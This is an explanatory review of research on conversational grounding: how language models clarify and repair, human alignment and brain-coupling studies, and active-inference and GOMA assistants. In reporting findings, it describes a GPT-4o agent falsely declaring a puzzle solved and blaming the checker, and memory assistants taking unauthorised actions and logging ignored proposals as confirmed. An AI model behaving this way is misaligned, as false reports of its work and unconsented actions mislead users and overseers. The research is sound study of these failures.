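When Ben said "Got it" about the green bag, he gave Ana evidence that he had understood, although he was thinking of the wrong bag. A language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to continue a conversation, can write "Got it" just as easily. Whether such models produce grounding acts, such as clarifying, acknowledging and repairing, is therefore a separate question from whether the model and its partner end up understanding each other.

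Researchers can count acts in a conversation much more easily than they can measure understanding. Clark's theory was hard to use for counting because researchers often can't tell where one cycle of presenting and accepting ends and the next begins. In the early 1990s, the computer scientist David Traum instead treated grounding as a series of separate acts, such as requesting or making a repair, which a program can label one message at a time. He developed this into a computational theory in 1994, and tests of language models still use similar lists of acts.

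### How often models ask and acknowledge

*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) compares how people and GPT-3.5 use three acts in conversation. A clarification checks what the other person meant, a follow-up question asks for more about something already understood, and an acknowledgement, such as "I see", signals understanding. The researchers took 100 conversations from each of three collections, which covered emotional support, English lessons and attempts to persuade someone to donate money. For each message by the supporter, teacher or persuader, GPT-3.5 wrote an alternative based on the conversation up to that point. GPT-4 then labelled the acts in both versions.

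On average, the model's messages were 77.5% less likely than people's to contain a grounding act. In emotional support conversations, people asked follow-up questions in 28% of their messages and the model in 11%. People clarified in 3% of theirs, and the model never did. But in the English lessons, both asked follow-up questions in about 12% of their messages.

GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, and the counting rule probably widened the gap. The researchers counted an acknowledgement only if it was the whole message, so they excluded a reply that began "I can understand why that would make you feel down" and went on to give advice. Chat models often reply this way.

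Shaikh and colleagues suspected that the gap comes from training models on the answers people prefer, but their evidence is mixed. In emotional support conversations, preference training reduced the share of the open model Mistral's messages that asked follow-up questions from 20% to 16%, but raised the share that gave acknowledgements from 12% to 19%. Another version of GPT-3.5 asked follow-up questions about as often as people did, so the gap isn't inevitable.

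Shaikh then worked with researchers at Microsoft on *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025). The paper compared logs of real use from WildChat and Bing Chat, which ran on older OpenAI models, with conversations in which a person played the assistant. The table shows the percentage of each party's turns that contained each act.

| Act | Model as assistant | Person as assistant |
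|---|---|---|
| Assistant asks for clarification | 2% | 2% |
| User asks for clarification | 6% | 3% |
| User repairs a misunderstanding | 18% | 3% |
| Assistant gives more than the user asked for | 45% | 5% |

The models asked for clarification as often as the human assistants did, but their users had to repair misunderstandings six times as often as people helped by a human. Users also asked nearly 16 times as many follow-up questions as the models did, compared with 1.7 times as many as the assistant when the assistant was a person. The requests may explain some of this difference, since the collections contain different tasks and a vague request for a piece of writing might need repair with any assistant.

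Vishwarupe, Jirotka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 designers, developers and other practitioners for *The Collaboration Gap in Human-AI Work*, and then proposed judging collaboration by who has to do the repairing. In the logs, the user did most of it.

Shaikh and colleagues also built a test called RIFTS from 1,740 opening requests in WildChat. Some requests are clear, while others, such as "I need to remove a heart", can't be answered without knowing more. Depending on the request, the model should ask for clarification, ask a follow-up question or do neither. Older models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, chose correctly 23% of the time on average, compared with 33% for guessing. They were right on 96% of the requests that needed no question and about 2% of the rest, because they almost never asked. The test checks only whether a model asks, and nobody answers its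 questions.

Grounding can also mean telling a partner that he is wrong. If someone asks how old the king of France is, a cooperative listener points out that France has no king. Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025), in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, asked GPT-4o and two small models, all now old, about the positions of German political parties, both directly and in questions that assumed a party held a position it did not. The direct questions showed what a model knew, so the researchers could tell ignorance from a failure to correct the user. The models had considerable difficulty rejecting the false assumptions. One of them answered that many voters were angry about a party's opposition to border controls, although the party supports such controls.

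### Whether understanding results

Researchers can test whether partners understand each other by giving them a task that they can't complete otherwise. Poelitz and colleagues had 40 people each solve puzzles with GPT-4.1, another older model. A helper could see a target pattern of four pieces, and a worker had to build it from 24 pieces, many of them alike. The person was the helper in half the pairs and the worker in the rest. In half the pairs, the helper also received pictures of the worker's progress. The same four pieces came up in every puzzle, so a pair could settle on short names for them, as people do with tangram figures.

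Person-model pairs built significantly more patterns correctly when they had a shared view. Their accuracy did not improve over the four puzzles, with or without it. Pairs of people talk and check more when they lack a shared view, but the person-model pairs wrote about as much in either case, and clarified and repaired misunderstandings less without one. In one exchange, a person placed a piece and asked, "is that right?" The model replied that it couldn't see the person's progress and went straight on to the next piece.

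The pairs' shared vocabulary was small and shrank from puzzle to puzzle. GPT-4.1 kept writing phrases like "the pink piece with a checkerboard pattern" where a person would soon have written "the checkerboard". The clearest convention came from the model, which sometimes mentioned a piece's identification number. Only the model could see these numbers at first, but people began to use them too. The study did not include a comparison group of human pairs using the same software, so typing instead of talking may explain some of the differences from earlier research.

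In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) later gave the recorded instructions to newer models. The most recent was GPT-5.5, which is no longer OpenAI's strongest model. When the models saw the pieces as images, GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on 3.5% of turns, GPT-5 on 16.7% and GPT-5.5 on 6.2%. Accuracy rose with each model, from 53% to 58% to 67% of placements, but GPT-5.5 asked less often than GPT-5.

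GPT-5 was fairly good at choosing when to ask questions, asking on 22% of the turns that the original worker had got wrong and 11% of those the worker had got right. This difference largely disappeared when the researchers described the pieces in words instead of showing them.

The researchers also asked the models how likely each piece was to be the one the helper meant. When instructions became vaguer, the models made more errors and stated more uncertainty. But when the researchers added pieces that resembled the right one, errors rose from 19% to 50% while the stated uncertainty hardly changed. A model often chose a look-alike almost as confidently as it would otherwise have chosen the right piece, which left it no reason to ask which one the helper meant.

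Poelitz and colleagues tested whether a human partner would still notice the mistake. They showed 210 people recorded exchanges from the helper's side and asked what they would do after each of GPT-4.1's placements. Each person saw one of five versions.

| What the helper saw | Accepted correct placements | Accepted wrong placements |
|---|---|---|
| The model's original message | 79% | 78% |
| The message and a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
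| The same, with doubt added to some wrong placements | 74% | 36% |
| The same, with doubt added when the model's stated uncertainty was high | 60% | 50% |
| The original message and a view of the worker's board | 65% | 30% |

With the original messages, which often just repeated the helper's own vague words, people couldn't tell correct placements from wrong ones at all. A precise description lets the helper check the result. Expressions of doubt helped further when the researchers, who knew the answers, attached them only to wrong placements. When these expressions were based on the model's own uncertainty instead, people rejected many more correct placements. The participants were judging recordings, so they couldn't ask the model questions.

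### Corrections that don't take hold

In one of the puzzle sessions, a person told GPT-4.1 to rotate a piece after placing it, and had to repeat the instruction in the next puzzle. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem within a single task. A user asks for help with a memo for "tomorrow's review". The assistant assumes the review is a board meeting and writes an upbeat, strategic memo. The user explains that the memo is for engineers who need to know why a launch failed. The assistant acknowledges this and adds some causes, but still plays down the failure.

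Bayes' rule shows how committing too early can cause this. Suppose a program thinks a board meeting and an engineering meeting equally likely, and then reads a hint that is 20 times as likely if the meeting is for engineers. (The numbers are invented.) The probability of an engineering meeting rises to 20/21, or 95%. If the program had begun 99% sure of a board meeting, the same hint would give

(0.01 × 20) / (0.01 × 20 + 0.99 × 1) = 0.17

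so it would still be planning mainly for the board. Lin and colleagues don't claim that language models contain such probabilities, only that they behave as if they had settled on one interpretation too soon.

Researchers tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both older models, on writing, planning and coding tasks. The models received equivalent information in different orders. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 50.0% of cases when the clarified request came first and 42.8% when the ambiguous one did. For Flash, the figures were 55.4% and 45.7%. Traces of the abandoned interpretation were about twice as strong in code as in prose, presumably because an early assumption affects how all the parts of a program fit together. Gemini 2.5 Pro also judged the results, which makes the exact figures less reliable.

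Pairs of models have related difficulties. In *PARLEY*, Hernandez and Wilson (2026) had two copies of GPT-4o, again an older model, work together on 400 puzzles, 100 of each of four kinds. The pairs had up to 30 turns and solved 60.5% of the puzzles.

- They did best, at 80%, when each agent saw a different version of a scene and they had to work out which objects were missing.
- They completed 73% of the grids in which one agent could place only crosses and the other only noughts.
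- One agent guided the other across a map it couldn't see in 55% of cases.
- When one had to describe a row of tangram figures for the other to reproduce, they succeeded in only 34%. People manage 78 to 96% in similar tasks, though the formats differ too much for an exact comparison.

Ignoring feedback was the failure most closely linked to losing. It occurred in 78.5% of the unsuccessful conversations and 21.5% of the successful ones. One pair submitted a sequence of figures, learned that two were wrong, tried another sequence and then submitted the first one again. Another pair had one square left to fix but declared the grid perfect and blamed the checking tool.

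Either poor grounding or poor perception could cause these failures. An agent that can't make out an abstract figure will describe it badly, however carefully it checks that its partner has understood. GPT-4o identified the failures in its own conversations, so it may have missed some kinds.

Noticing a misunderstanding can also require knowledge of the task. *Understanding Common Ground Misalignment in Goal-Oriented Dialog* (Sarkar, Srikanth and colleagues, 2025) examines 200 chats in which people helped each other with the Ubuntu operating system. In one chat, the person asking for help typed the word "try" into the computer, thinking it was part of a command. GPT-4o recognised obvious misunderstandings but missed this one.

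Misunderstandings occurred in 53% of the chats that solved the problem and 64% of those that made no progress. The difference is modest, so people can evidently recover from many misunderstandings. Requests for repair went unanswered more often in the chats that made no progress (31%) than in those that solved the problem (23%).

In all these tests the partners communicate mainly in words. Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf (2026), in *Belief Without Behavior*, tested whether models can also guide a partner through movement, gaze and facial expressions. One simulated character knows which of two boxes contains a reward and must lead another character to it, or in some games away from it. The researchers ran 200 games with each of 11 models that process both images and text.

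None of the 11 models could both give clear signals and respond to them. The largest, InternVL-14B, consistently moved and looked towards the right box when it was supposed to help, but the other character's choice was almost unrelated to those signals. Instructing models to reason about the partner's beliefs did not reliably change their behaviour. A program with a hand-built module for tracking beliefs succeeded in both roles, so the game is solvable. However, the same research group built that program, and the comparison doesn't show how people would do. The 11 models were also small, with at most 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), so the results are weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026.

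### Telling common ground from imitation

Even if models produced more grounding acts, they might not be building common ground. A model trained on many conversations in which people say "I see" and repeat each other's words can reproduce the pattern without keeping track of what anyone has agreed. Poelitz and colleagues raise this objection to studies in which people and models come to use the same words for things. Shaikh and colleagues likewise state that counting grounding acts doesn't imply that models genuinely understand.

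A model's clarifying questions might do harm. *Is That Clear?* (2026) argues that users who answer them may feel better understood and therefore be less inclined to check the model's answer, even when it is still wrong.

Whether a language model can share beliefs at all is a separate dispute, but an experiment can show whether a model acts differently depending on what it and its partner have established. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, designed one for assistants that remember past conversations. In their example, an assistant offers to decline all future sales pitches without consulting the user. The user accepts in one version of the history and changes the subject in the other. When a sales pitch arrives weeks later, the assistant should decline it in the first version and ask the user in the second.

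An assistant scores a point only if it gets both versions right. One that always acts or always asks scores 0, and one that tossed a coin to choose would score 0.25 on average. The offer and the sales pitch are identical in the two versions, so the assistant can score reliably only by taking account of how the user responded.

Chen and colleagues tested small models from 2026, including GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with several memory systems. The models scored between 0.00 and 0.23, below what a coin toss would score. None scored above 0.14 when given the entire conversation history instead of a summary. The evidence was available to the models in 71% of the errors they made with the full history, so forgetting doesn't explain most of those errors. Larger models may do better.

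Memory can also make things worse. The researchers tested Hermes and OpenJarvis, two complete personal assistants that store notes about their users. Some of the assistants' proposals ended up in these notes even though the user had ignored them. The assistants recorded 86 to 100% of those as confirmed information or facts about the user, as if the user had asked for them.

A similar comparison could test shared names. Suppose a model and Ana have come to call a tangram figure "the ice skater", and Ben then takes Ana's place. A model that keeps track of what it has established with each partner should give Ben a full description and go back to the short name when Ana returns. A model that shortens whatever it has said before would use the short name with both. Passing would rule out imitation of the surface pattern, which a count of acts can't do. It wouldn't prove that the model has common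 ground in the full, open sense, because a record of who accepted what might be enough to pass.

### Prompting, training and keeping a record

The easiest way to change a model's behaviour is to add instructions to its prompt. In the emotional support conversations, instructions raised GPT-3.5's follow-up questions from 11% of messages to 42%, compared with 28% for people. The model's agreement with people about where to ask such questions also more than doubled, though it remained low. Clarifications rose only from 0% to about 1%, and they didn't occur where people had clarified.

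A second program can help a language model judge when to ask a question. For RIFTS, Shaikh and colleagues trained one to predict from a user's first message whether the user would later have to clarify, repair or follow up. Depending on the prediction, the program added an instruction to ask a suitable question. With this help, the small model Llama 3.1 8B chose correctly 54% of the time, more than twice the average for models without it. The gain could be smaller in ordinary use, because the researchers had selected the test requests with the same kind of predictor, trained on separate data.

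Hernandez and Wilson wrote instructions to counter the failures they had found. For example, they told the agents to process all feedback and confirm that they understood each other. The agents then solved 70.5% of 200 puzzles, up from 60.5% of 400. The overall gain is statistically significant (p = 0.019), but the gain on each kind of puzzle is not. Some of the instructions were general problem-solving advice, such as changing one thing at a time, so better grounding may account for only part of the gain.

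When Lin and colleagues told the model to explicitly discard its earlier interpretation, fewer traces of it remained in the final answer. In a small experiment, the traces disappeared when the model had to resolve the ambiguity before writing.

Training can change the model itself. *CollabLLM* (2025) addresses a weakness in rewarding a model for one reply at a time, which is that a clarifying question contains no answer and so looks like a poor reply. Its method values each reply by where the conversation is likely to go next:

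value of a reply = average of R(whole conversation; user's goal)

Here R measures how well a complete conversation serves the user's goal, and the average is taken over several simulated continuations. Training then makes the model more likely to give replies with higher values.

Suppose a user writes only "write me a résumé". If the model guesses what the user wants, there is a 20% chance that the guess is right and the conversation scores 10. Otherwise the user has to make repeated corrections, and it scores 5. The guess is worth 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 6. If the model first asks about the user's experience, the conversation takes longer but reliably scores 8, so the question is the better reply. (These numbers are also invented.)

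Poelitz and colleagues cite this research as evidence that people and AI collaborate better when developers adapt models to do more to build common ground. The method depends on how realistic the simulated continuations are. If simulated users patiently answer every question, the model may learn to ask more questions than real users will tolerate.

Developers could also train models to form shared shorthand, for instance by training them on conversations in which people gradually shorten their descriptions, or by rewarding a pair that succeeds with fewer words. This might be useful because GPT-4.1 gave long descriptions in the puzzle task. The training would have to reward being understood as well as being brief, or the model could learn to shorten a name before its partner has accepted it.

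Imitating successful behaviour step by step may not be enough to teach a model to cooperate. Yan and colleagues trained two InternVL models to imitate the individual actions of the program that had succeeded in the box game. When the characters were supposed to cooperate, both models did worse than they had before the training. Yan and colleagues suggest rewarding the outcome of the whole game instead, which is close to the idea behind CollabLLM.

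Another remedy is to keep a record of what the partners have agreed, without changing the model. Chen and colleagues built a Grounding Layer that lists each arrangement, who proposed it, whether the user accepted it and when it applies. Before the assistant does anything consequential, the layer checks this list and, if necessary, the original conversation.

With the full history available, the layer raised the score on the paired test from 0.06 to 0.56 for DeepSeek-Flash and from 0.13 to 0.49 for Qwen3.8-Flash. With one of the memory systems, the layer reduced the rate of unauthorised actions from 30% to 9% for DeepSeek and from 44% to 8% for Qwen. These are the largest gains of any remedy, but the test was built around the same distinction that the layer records.

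Longer reasoning alone helped much less. It raised DeepSeek's score from 0.04 to 0.07 when the model received only the content of past proposals, and from 0.43 to 0.73 when the model was also told which proposals the user had accepted.

In the paired test, the user either explicitly accepts a proposal or ignores it. Real users are less clear. In WildChat, they didn't take up 24% of the assistant's proposals and accepted another 41% only implicitly, for example by carrying on as if the matter were settled. Chen and colleagues found that assistants responded to implicit acceptance much as they did to no response, so a record of agreements would often depend on guessing whether the user had agreed.

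## How far minds converge when people talk

People who talk for a while often start to sound alike. The students in the tangram task settled on the same names for the figures, and conversation partners tend to pick up each other's accent, posture and speed of talking. In 2004, the psychologists Martin Pickering and Simon Garrod proposed that conversation works because of this kind of copying. If their interactive alignment theory is right, people can understand each other without keeping track of each other's beliefs.

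The theory relies on priming, an automatic process that takes little effort, in which hearing or using a word or grammatical structure makes it easier to use again soon afterwards. According to the theory, priming works on sounds, words, grammar and meaning, and alignment at one level promotes alignment at the others. Two people who use the same words in the same constructions should therefore end up with similar situation models, their mental pictures of what they are talking about. This would give them matching mental states, though not necessarily open ones.

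### Does copying lead to understanding?

The strongest evidence that people copy each other's grammar comes from experiments by Branigan and colleagues, in which two people take turns describing pictures. One of them secretly works for the researchers and follows a script. If she says "the girl giving the boy the book" instead of "the girl giving the book to the boy", the other becomes more likely to use the same order for the next picture, even with a different verb. But participants are only allowed to describe the picture or say "Please repeat", which leaves out most of what people do in conversation.

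In *Divergence in Dialogue*, Healey, Purver and Howes (2014) looked for the same effect in two collections of everyday British conversations, one with 6,616 turns by 92 people and the other with 95,169 turns by 2,020 people. They measured how much grammar each turn shared with the partner's five previous turns. For comparison, they made artificial conversations by mixing each person's real turns with random turns from elsewhere in the collection. They also adjusted for repeated words, because repeating a word often means repeating the grammar that goes with it.

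People shared less grammar with their partner's last turn than chance predicts. On a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (a verbatim repeat), similarity was 0.024 below chance in the smaller collection and 0.011 below in the larger. This shortfall faded over the next few turns, whereas priming should raise similarity most at first and then weaken. People didn't repeat their own grammar more than chance predicts either.

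Healey and colleagues explain that people often reuse a word to do something new with it. If Ana says "The tent is in the green bag", Ben may reply "Which green bag?" He repeats two of her words in a different construction because he is asking a question about her statement.

The comparison with random turns may account for part of the shortfall, because questions and answers differ in grammar and sit next to each other more often in real conversations than in random pairings. Adjusting for repeated words may also remove some real priming, since the theory expects shared words to bring shared grammar. The activity seems to matter too. In an earlier study that Healey and colleagues review, people repeated each other's grammar more than chance when describing routes face to face, but less than chance in telephone conversations on set topics.

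So priming may well occur in everyday conversation, but the need to give a useful reply seems to outweigh it. People mostly understand each other in such conversations, so they can't depend on general copying of grammar to do so.

Healey and colleagues did not measure understanding. Fusaroli and colleagues (2012) came closer by having pairs discuss a perceptual task and comparing how they spoke with how well they decided. Pairs who selectively matched each other's task-relevant vocabulary tended to make better joint decisions, but copying each other's language in general was not associated with better decisions. This makes sense because two people deciding whose eyesight to trust, for example, need to mean the same thing by "fairly sure" but don't need to build their sentences the same way. The result is a correlation, so pairs who were already working well together may have found it easier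 to settle on useful words.

*Who Accommodates Whom?*, a paper on conversations between people and AI, cites a study of collaborative problem solving. Over time, the partners' words and grammar became less alike, while the meanings they expressed became more alike.

### Measuring two brains

If people can understand each other better while sounding less alike, researchers need another way to measure how closely their thoughts match. Some compare brain activity. In *Speaker–listener neural coupling underlies successful communication* (Stephens, Silbert and Hasson, 2010), a woman told an unrehearsed 15-minute story about her schooldays in an fMRI scanner, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow. Eleven people later heard the recording in the scanner. For each small area of the brain, the researchers tried to predict the listeners' activity from the speaker's activity in the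 same area, shifted by up to six seconds in either direction.

The predictions worked in many brain areas, including some that process sound, language and other people's intentions. In most of them, the listeners' activity lagged one to three seconds behind the speaker's. This coupling disappeared when people who knew no Russian listened to a story in Russian. It also disappeared when the researchers compared the listeners' activity with the same speaker's activity during a different story, so hearing speech is not enough to produce it. *Measuring speaker–listener neural coupling with functional near infrared spectroscopy* used a different method of recording brain activity and also found that coupling disappears when the listener doesn't know the language.

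Stephens and colleagues then asked the listeners to write down the story. Those with more widespread coupling tended to have understood more, but the correlation of 0.55 was not significant by the usual standard (p < 0.07). The correlation was 0.75 for the areas where the listener's activity ran ahead of the speaker's, which the researchers interpret as a sign that good listeners predict what is coming. That was the strongest of several correlations from only 11 people, so it may well be an overestimate.

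The listeners in this experiment heard a recording and couldn't reply, so nobody held a conversation. Berni and colleagues (2026) distinguish designs that record two people one after the other from hyperscanning, which records both while they interact.

Stolk, Noordzij and colleagues used hyperscanning on pairs who had to invent their own signals (*Cerebral coherence between communicators marks the emergence of meaning*, 2014). *Conceptual Alignment*, by Stolk, Verhagen and Toni, describes the game. Each player controls a shape on a digital board, but only one, the communicator, sees where both shapes should end up and which way they should point. The communicator has five seconds to convey this by moving his own shape. He might pause on the square where his partner's shape belongs, then wiggle to show its orientation. In some pairs, the number of wiggles came to stand for the number of quarter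 turns.

If priming coordinates the players, their brain activity should rise and fall together with each signal. If they instead rely on an agreement about how to use the signals, their shared activity should follow the slower process of reaching that agreement. The researchers found synchronised activity in the players' right temporal lobes over periods longer than the individual signals. This synchrony occurred in real pairs, but not when the researchers matched a communicator with somebody else's partner.

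This counts against priming as the main explanation. But real partners also succeed and fail together, so growing confidence or frustration might produce some of the slow synchrony.

The brain synchrony also appeared only when the players faced new problems, not familiar ones for which they already had a signal both understood. Two people can therefore understand each other without this synchrony, which may be a sign that they are still working out what a signal means.

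### Using a language model to link two brains

Comparing two people's brain activity directly doesn't show what makes it alike, since any noise they both hear, for example, could increase the similarity. In *A shared linguistic space for transmitting our thoughts from brain to brain* (2023; final version 2024), Zada, Goldstein and colleagues tried to isolate the similarity due to language. They used electrodes on the surface of the brain to record five pairs of epilepsy patients while each pair talked freely, face to face.

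The researchers used GPT-2, an early language model, to represent each word as a long list of numbers. The numbers depend on context, so "cold" gets different numbers when it describes the weather than when it describes an unfriendly person. The researchers trained a program to predict the speaker's brain activity from these numbers, and tested whether the same program could predict the listener's activity in parts of the conversation not used in training.

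It could, and the best match was between the speaker's activity about 425 milliseconds before a word and the listener's activity about 125 milliseconds after it. Numbers that did not reflect the context gave weaker predictions, and random numbers gave almost none. Something related to the word in its context therefore seems to appear first in the speaker's brain and then in the listener's.

The numbers may capture meaning as well as sound. In *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space*, Zada, Nastase and colleagues (2025) trained similar programs on the brain activity of people listening to a story in English, Chinese or French. A program trained on listeners in one language could also predict the brain activity of people who heard the story in another.

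But GPT-2 received only the words of the conversation. When Ana asked for "the green bag" and Ben thought of the wrong one, the transcript and the numbers would have been the same as if he had thought of the right one. The program might predict the activity in both their brains well without any sign that they had different bags in mind.

### After the conversation

People may also keep thinking alike after they stop talking. Sievers, Welker and colleagues (2024), in *Consensus-building conversation leads to neural alignment*, scanned the brains of 49 business students while they watched ambiguous film clips with the sound off. Most of them then met in nine groups of three to six people and tried to agree on what was happening in each clip. A control group of nine people did not discuss the clips. Everyone then watched the clips again in the scanner, along with new scenes from the same films.

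Members of the same discussion group responded more alike the second time, while responses in the control group mostly became less alike. The discussion groups also responded more alike to the new scenes, which they had never discussed. This suggests that they had come to share a way of interpreting the films, not just a set of agreed answers.

Pairs whose beliefs, as measured by questionnaire, became more similar also tended to become more similar in brain activity, but the correlation was only 0.09, so one change accounted for less than 1% of the variation in the other.

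*Having a chat and then watching a movie* suggests that talking together may be enough to produce part of the effect. Pairs talked about something unrelated to the film they were about to see. Their brains then responded to the film more similarly than before, and the increase was greater than between people who had each talked to somebody else. The students in Sievers's groups may likewise have become more alike partly because they had spent time together. Researchers could test this by having some groups discuss the clips and others talk for just as long about something else.

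Sievers and colleagues also found that public agreement may hide private differences. Students whom others saw as having high status talked more, and their groups rated them as more influential. They also tended to cast doubt on other people's suggestions, for instance by asking "Really?" But brain activity was less similar in groups with such members. The researchers suspect that the others went along with them without being convinced. Students who were well connected in their class did more to draw others out, and the members of their groups became more alike.

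The participants had little personal stake in what a film character was up to, and Sievers and colleagues warn that moral questions might give different results. *The emergence of moral alignment within human groups* found that people's private judgements of ambiguous moral dilemmas also moved towards their group's consensus. These judgements moved more when activity in an area of the left frontal lobe had been more synchronised during the discussion.

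None of these measures can detect whether mental states are open. The two library guards who separately saw the student spill coffee might well have had similar brain activity at that moment, but neither knew what the other had seen. Similar brain activity is at best evidence that two people are processing something in similar ways. To find out whether they understand it the same way, researchers need other evidence, such as a retelling or a joint decision.

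### Communicating to confirm that we are alike

Vasil and colleagues offer an explanation of why people want to align their minds in the first place. It uses active inference, a theory in which living things try to avoid surprises, both by correcting their beliefs and by acting to make the world fit them. The quantity they keep low is called free energy. It is an upper limit on how surprising an observation is, and one way to write it is

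F = −ln p(s) + D

Here p(s) is the probability the agent had assigned to the observation s, so the surprise, −ln p(s), is high for unlikely observations. D measures how far the agent's belief about what caused the observation is from the belief Bayes' rule would give. D can't be negative, so free energy is never less than the surprise.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Ana explains where the tent is and is 80% sure that Ben has understood. He then gives her a blank look, which she thinks he would do 10% of the time if he had understood and 70% of the time if he hadn't. The probability of a blank look was 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.22, so the surprise is −ln 0.22 = 1.51. If she remains 80% sure that he has understood, D is 0.40 and the free energy is 1.91. If she follows Bayes' rule and lowers her confidence to 36%, D falls to 0 and the free energy to 1.51.

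Ana can't reduce it any further by changing what she believes about Ben. But she can explain again, which makes Ben more likely to nod than to give her another blank look.

Vasil and colleagues propose that evolution has given people a prior belief that their mental states are like those of other people. This belief makes signs of misunderstanding surprising, and people communicate to gather evidence that they are alike. Communication also makes people more alike, so the belief tends to be self-fulfilling.

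This account easily explains why people share feelings. Saying "What a beautiful day!" accomplishes no task, but a smile in reply is evidence that the other person feels the same. The account also fits the finding that speakers overestimate how much their listeners know, though a simpler explanation is that people find it hard to set aside their own knowledge.

Vasil and colleagues make the testable prediction that people will treat partners who keep giving evidence of not being aligned with them as unreliable sources, and eventually ignore them. They see an example in an experiment where 12-month-olds pointed less and less for an adult who didn't share their interest in a puppet. But that experiment was already known when they proposed the theory, and the children may have pointed less simply because they learned that pointing for this adult achieved nothing.

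A better test would use two partners who are equally friendly and helpful, one of whom keeps showing that she sees things differently. If people paid as much attention to her as to the other partner, the prediction would be wrong. Defenders of the theory might still be able to explain that result, because active inference also gives agents a reason to seek information, and a partner who sees things differently can be informative. They would have to say in advance when people should become curious about such a partner and when they should give up on her.

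### Agents that model a different mind

Pitliya and colleagues (2025) use active inference to build cooperative agents without assuming that the agents are alike. Earlier agents of this kind mostly had the same model of the world or the same goals. In the new design, the agent keeps its own beliefs separate from its beliefs about what the other agent believes, so it can represent a partner who lacks information or is mistaken.

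The agent plans by building a tree of possible futures:

1. It considers what the other agent would probably do, given that agent's beliefs and goals.
2. For each of those actions, it considers what it could do itself.
3. It works out what each of them would then observe, and how their beliefs would change.
4. It compares the results and chooses the action with the lowest expected free energy. This favours actions that lead to outcomes it prefers or that teach it something.

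The researchers tested the design on a three-by-three grid. In the first task, two agents started in opposite corners and had to swap places. Without theory of mind, both took the shortest route, met in the central square and got stuck there permanently. When one agent had theory of mind, it expected the other to go through the centre, so it went round.

In the second task, both agents knew of an apple in one corner, and more apples could appear in other squares. Without theory of mind, both agents went for the known apple, and only one got it. An agent with theory of mind left that apple to its partner, searched elsewhere and found another. Nobody had programmed the agents to prefer cooperating or avoiding collisions.

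These results show that the design can work, but not how reliably it does. Pitliya and colleagues illustrate each task with example runs and leave averages over many runs to later research. The search for a second apple could easily have failed, since apples appeared at random. The first task also used a weak baseline, because the agents without theory of mind assumed that their partner was equally likely to make any permitted move. Even the simple assumption that others usually head straight for their goal might have prevented the collision.

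The agent with theory of mind also knew its partner's goal from the start, and its partner never had theory of mind. If both agents had used theory of mind in the first task, each would presumably have expected the other to take the centre, and both would have gone the long way round. One could have avoided this by saying which way it was going, but these agents cannot communicate.

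## An assistant that speaks when a partner's plan needs it

One remark could have kept the two agents on the grid from blocking each other, but a robot that announced every move would annoy people. Messages take attention, and Ying and colleagues cite earlier research in which too much communication made teams perform worse. So an assistant has to decide when to speak as well as what to say.

Goal-Oriented Mental Alignment (GOMA) is a method for deciding when an assistant should speak. Its motivation comes from Tomasello and Clark, but the assistant tries to align only the beliefs that matter to the person's goal.

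### How the assistant models its partner

A mind in GOMA has two levels. The lower level is the agent's belief about the physical world, such as where the plates are. The upper level adds what the partner believes about that world and what the partner wants. The robot can therefore represent that Ana thinks the plates are in the fridge when they are on the coffee table. It doesn't represent what Ana thinks the robot believes. Ying and colleagues limit the depth because people in experiments rarely reason about more than two levels.

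The robot can't observe Ana's beliefs, so it works with a set of samples, each of which is an imagined Ana with her own beliefs and goal. At every step, the program does the following for each sample:

1. It draws a goal at random, favouring the goals that best fit what Ana has said and done.
2. It draws a possible state of the home from the robot's own beliefs, and works out what Ana would see of it from where she is.
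3. It updates the imagined Ana's beliefs with what she would see and with anything the robot has just told her.
4. It runs a planner to predict what she would do next.

Averaging over the samples gives the plan the robot expects from the real Ana.

The robot then simulates making possible remarks, considering only facts it is nearly certain of. For each fact, it copies its own belief into the imagined minds, leaves their other beliefs alone, and runs the planner again. Ying and colleagues call this merging. To decide whether to ask something, the robot instead copies what an imagined Ana might know into its own mind and checks whether its plan would change.

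### What a remark is worth

The reward for telling someone a fact is the difference it makes to her plan, minus the cost of speaking, C:

reward = KL(plan after ‖ plan before) − C

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(action) × ln[P(action) / Q(action)]

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero if the two are identical. Its unit is the nat when it is calculated with natural logarithms.

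Suppose Ana is setting the table and thinks the plates are equally likely to be in any of four places, so she would look first in each with probability 0.25. The robot has seen them on the coffee table. If it told her, she would go there with probability 0.97 and to each of the other places with probability 0.01. The divergence is

0.97 × ln(0.97 / 0.25) + 3 × 0.01 × ln(0.01 / 0.25) = 1.32 − 0.10 = 1.22 nats

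If the penalty for speaking is 0.5, the remark is worth 0.72 and silence is worth 0, so the robot speaks. It may also know where the wine glasses are, but if Ana doesn't need them, hearing about them wouldn't change her plan. That remark would be worth 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, so the robot doesn't mention them. If several messages are worth more than silence, it picks the one worth the most.

GPT-4 puts the chosen message into ordinary English and extracts facts from the person's replies. The decision to speak comes from the calculation.

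### Results in two simulated households

The first test used a version of the game *Overcooked* in which two cooks work in separate rooms and can't see each other. Cooked food gradually cools, so finishing the burger long before the fries are ready makes the meal worse. The assistant could report its own progress or ask about its partner's. The partner was a simulated person who used the planner from Bayesian Delegation.

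Pairs with GOMA needed 46.8 steps on average, and one cook alone would have needed 44.6% more. Most cooking goes faster with two cooks, so this figure doesn't isolate the value of talking. The total cost is more informative because it adds up steps, messages and a penalty for cold food, and Ying and colleagues report it for assistants that differ only in how they communicate. The total cost was 58.1 with GOMA and 65.1 with an assistant that never spoke. It was 72.0 with an assistant that followed simple rules, announcing each finished sub-task and regularly asking for news, so that assistant's talking did more harm than good.

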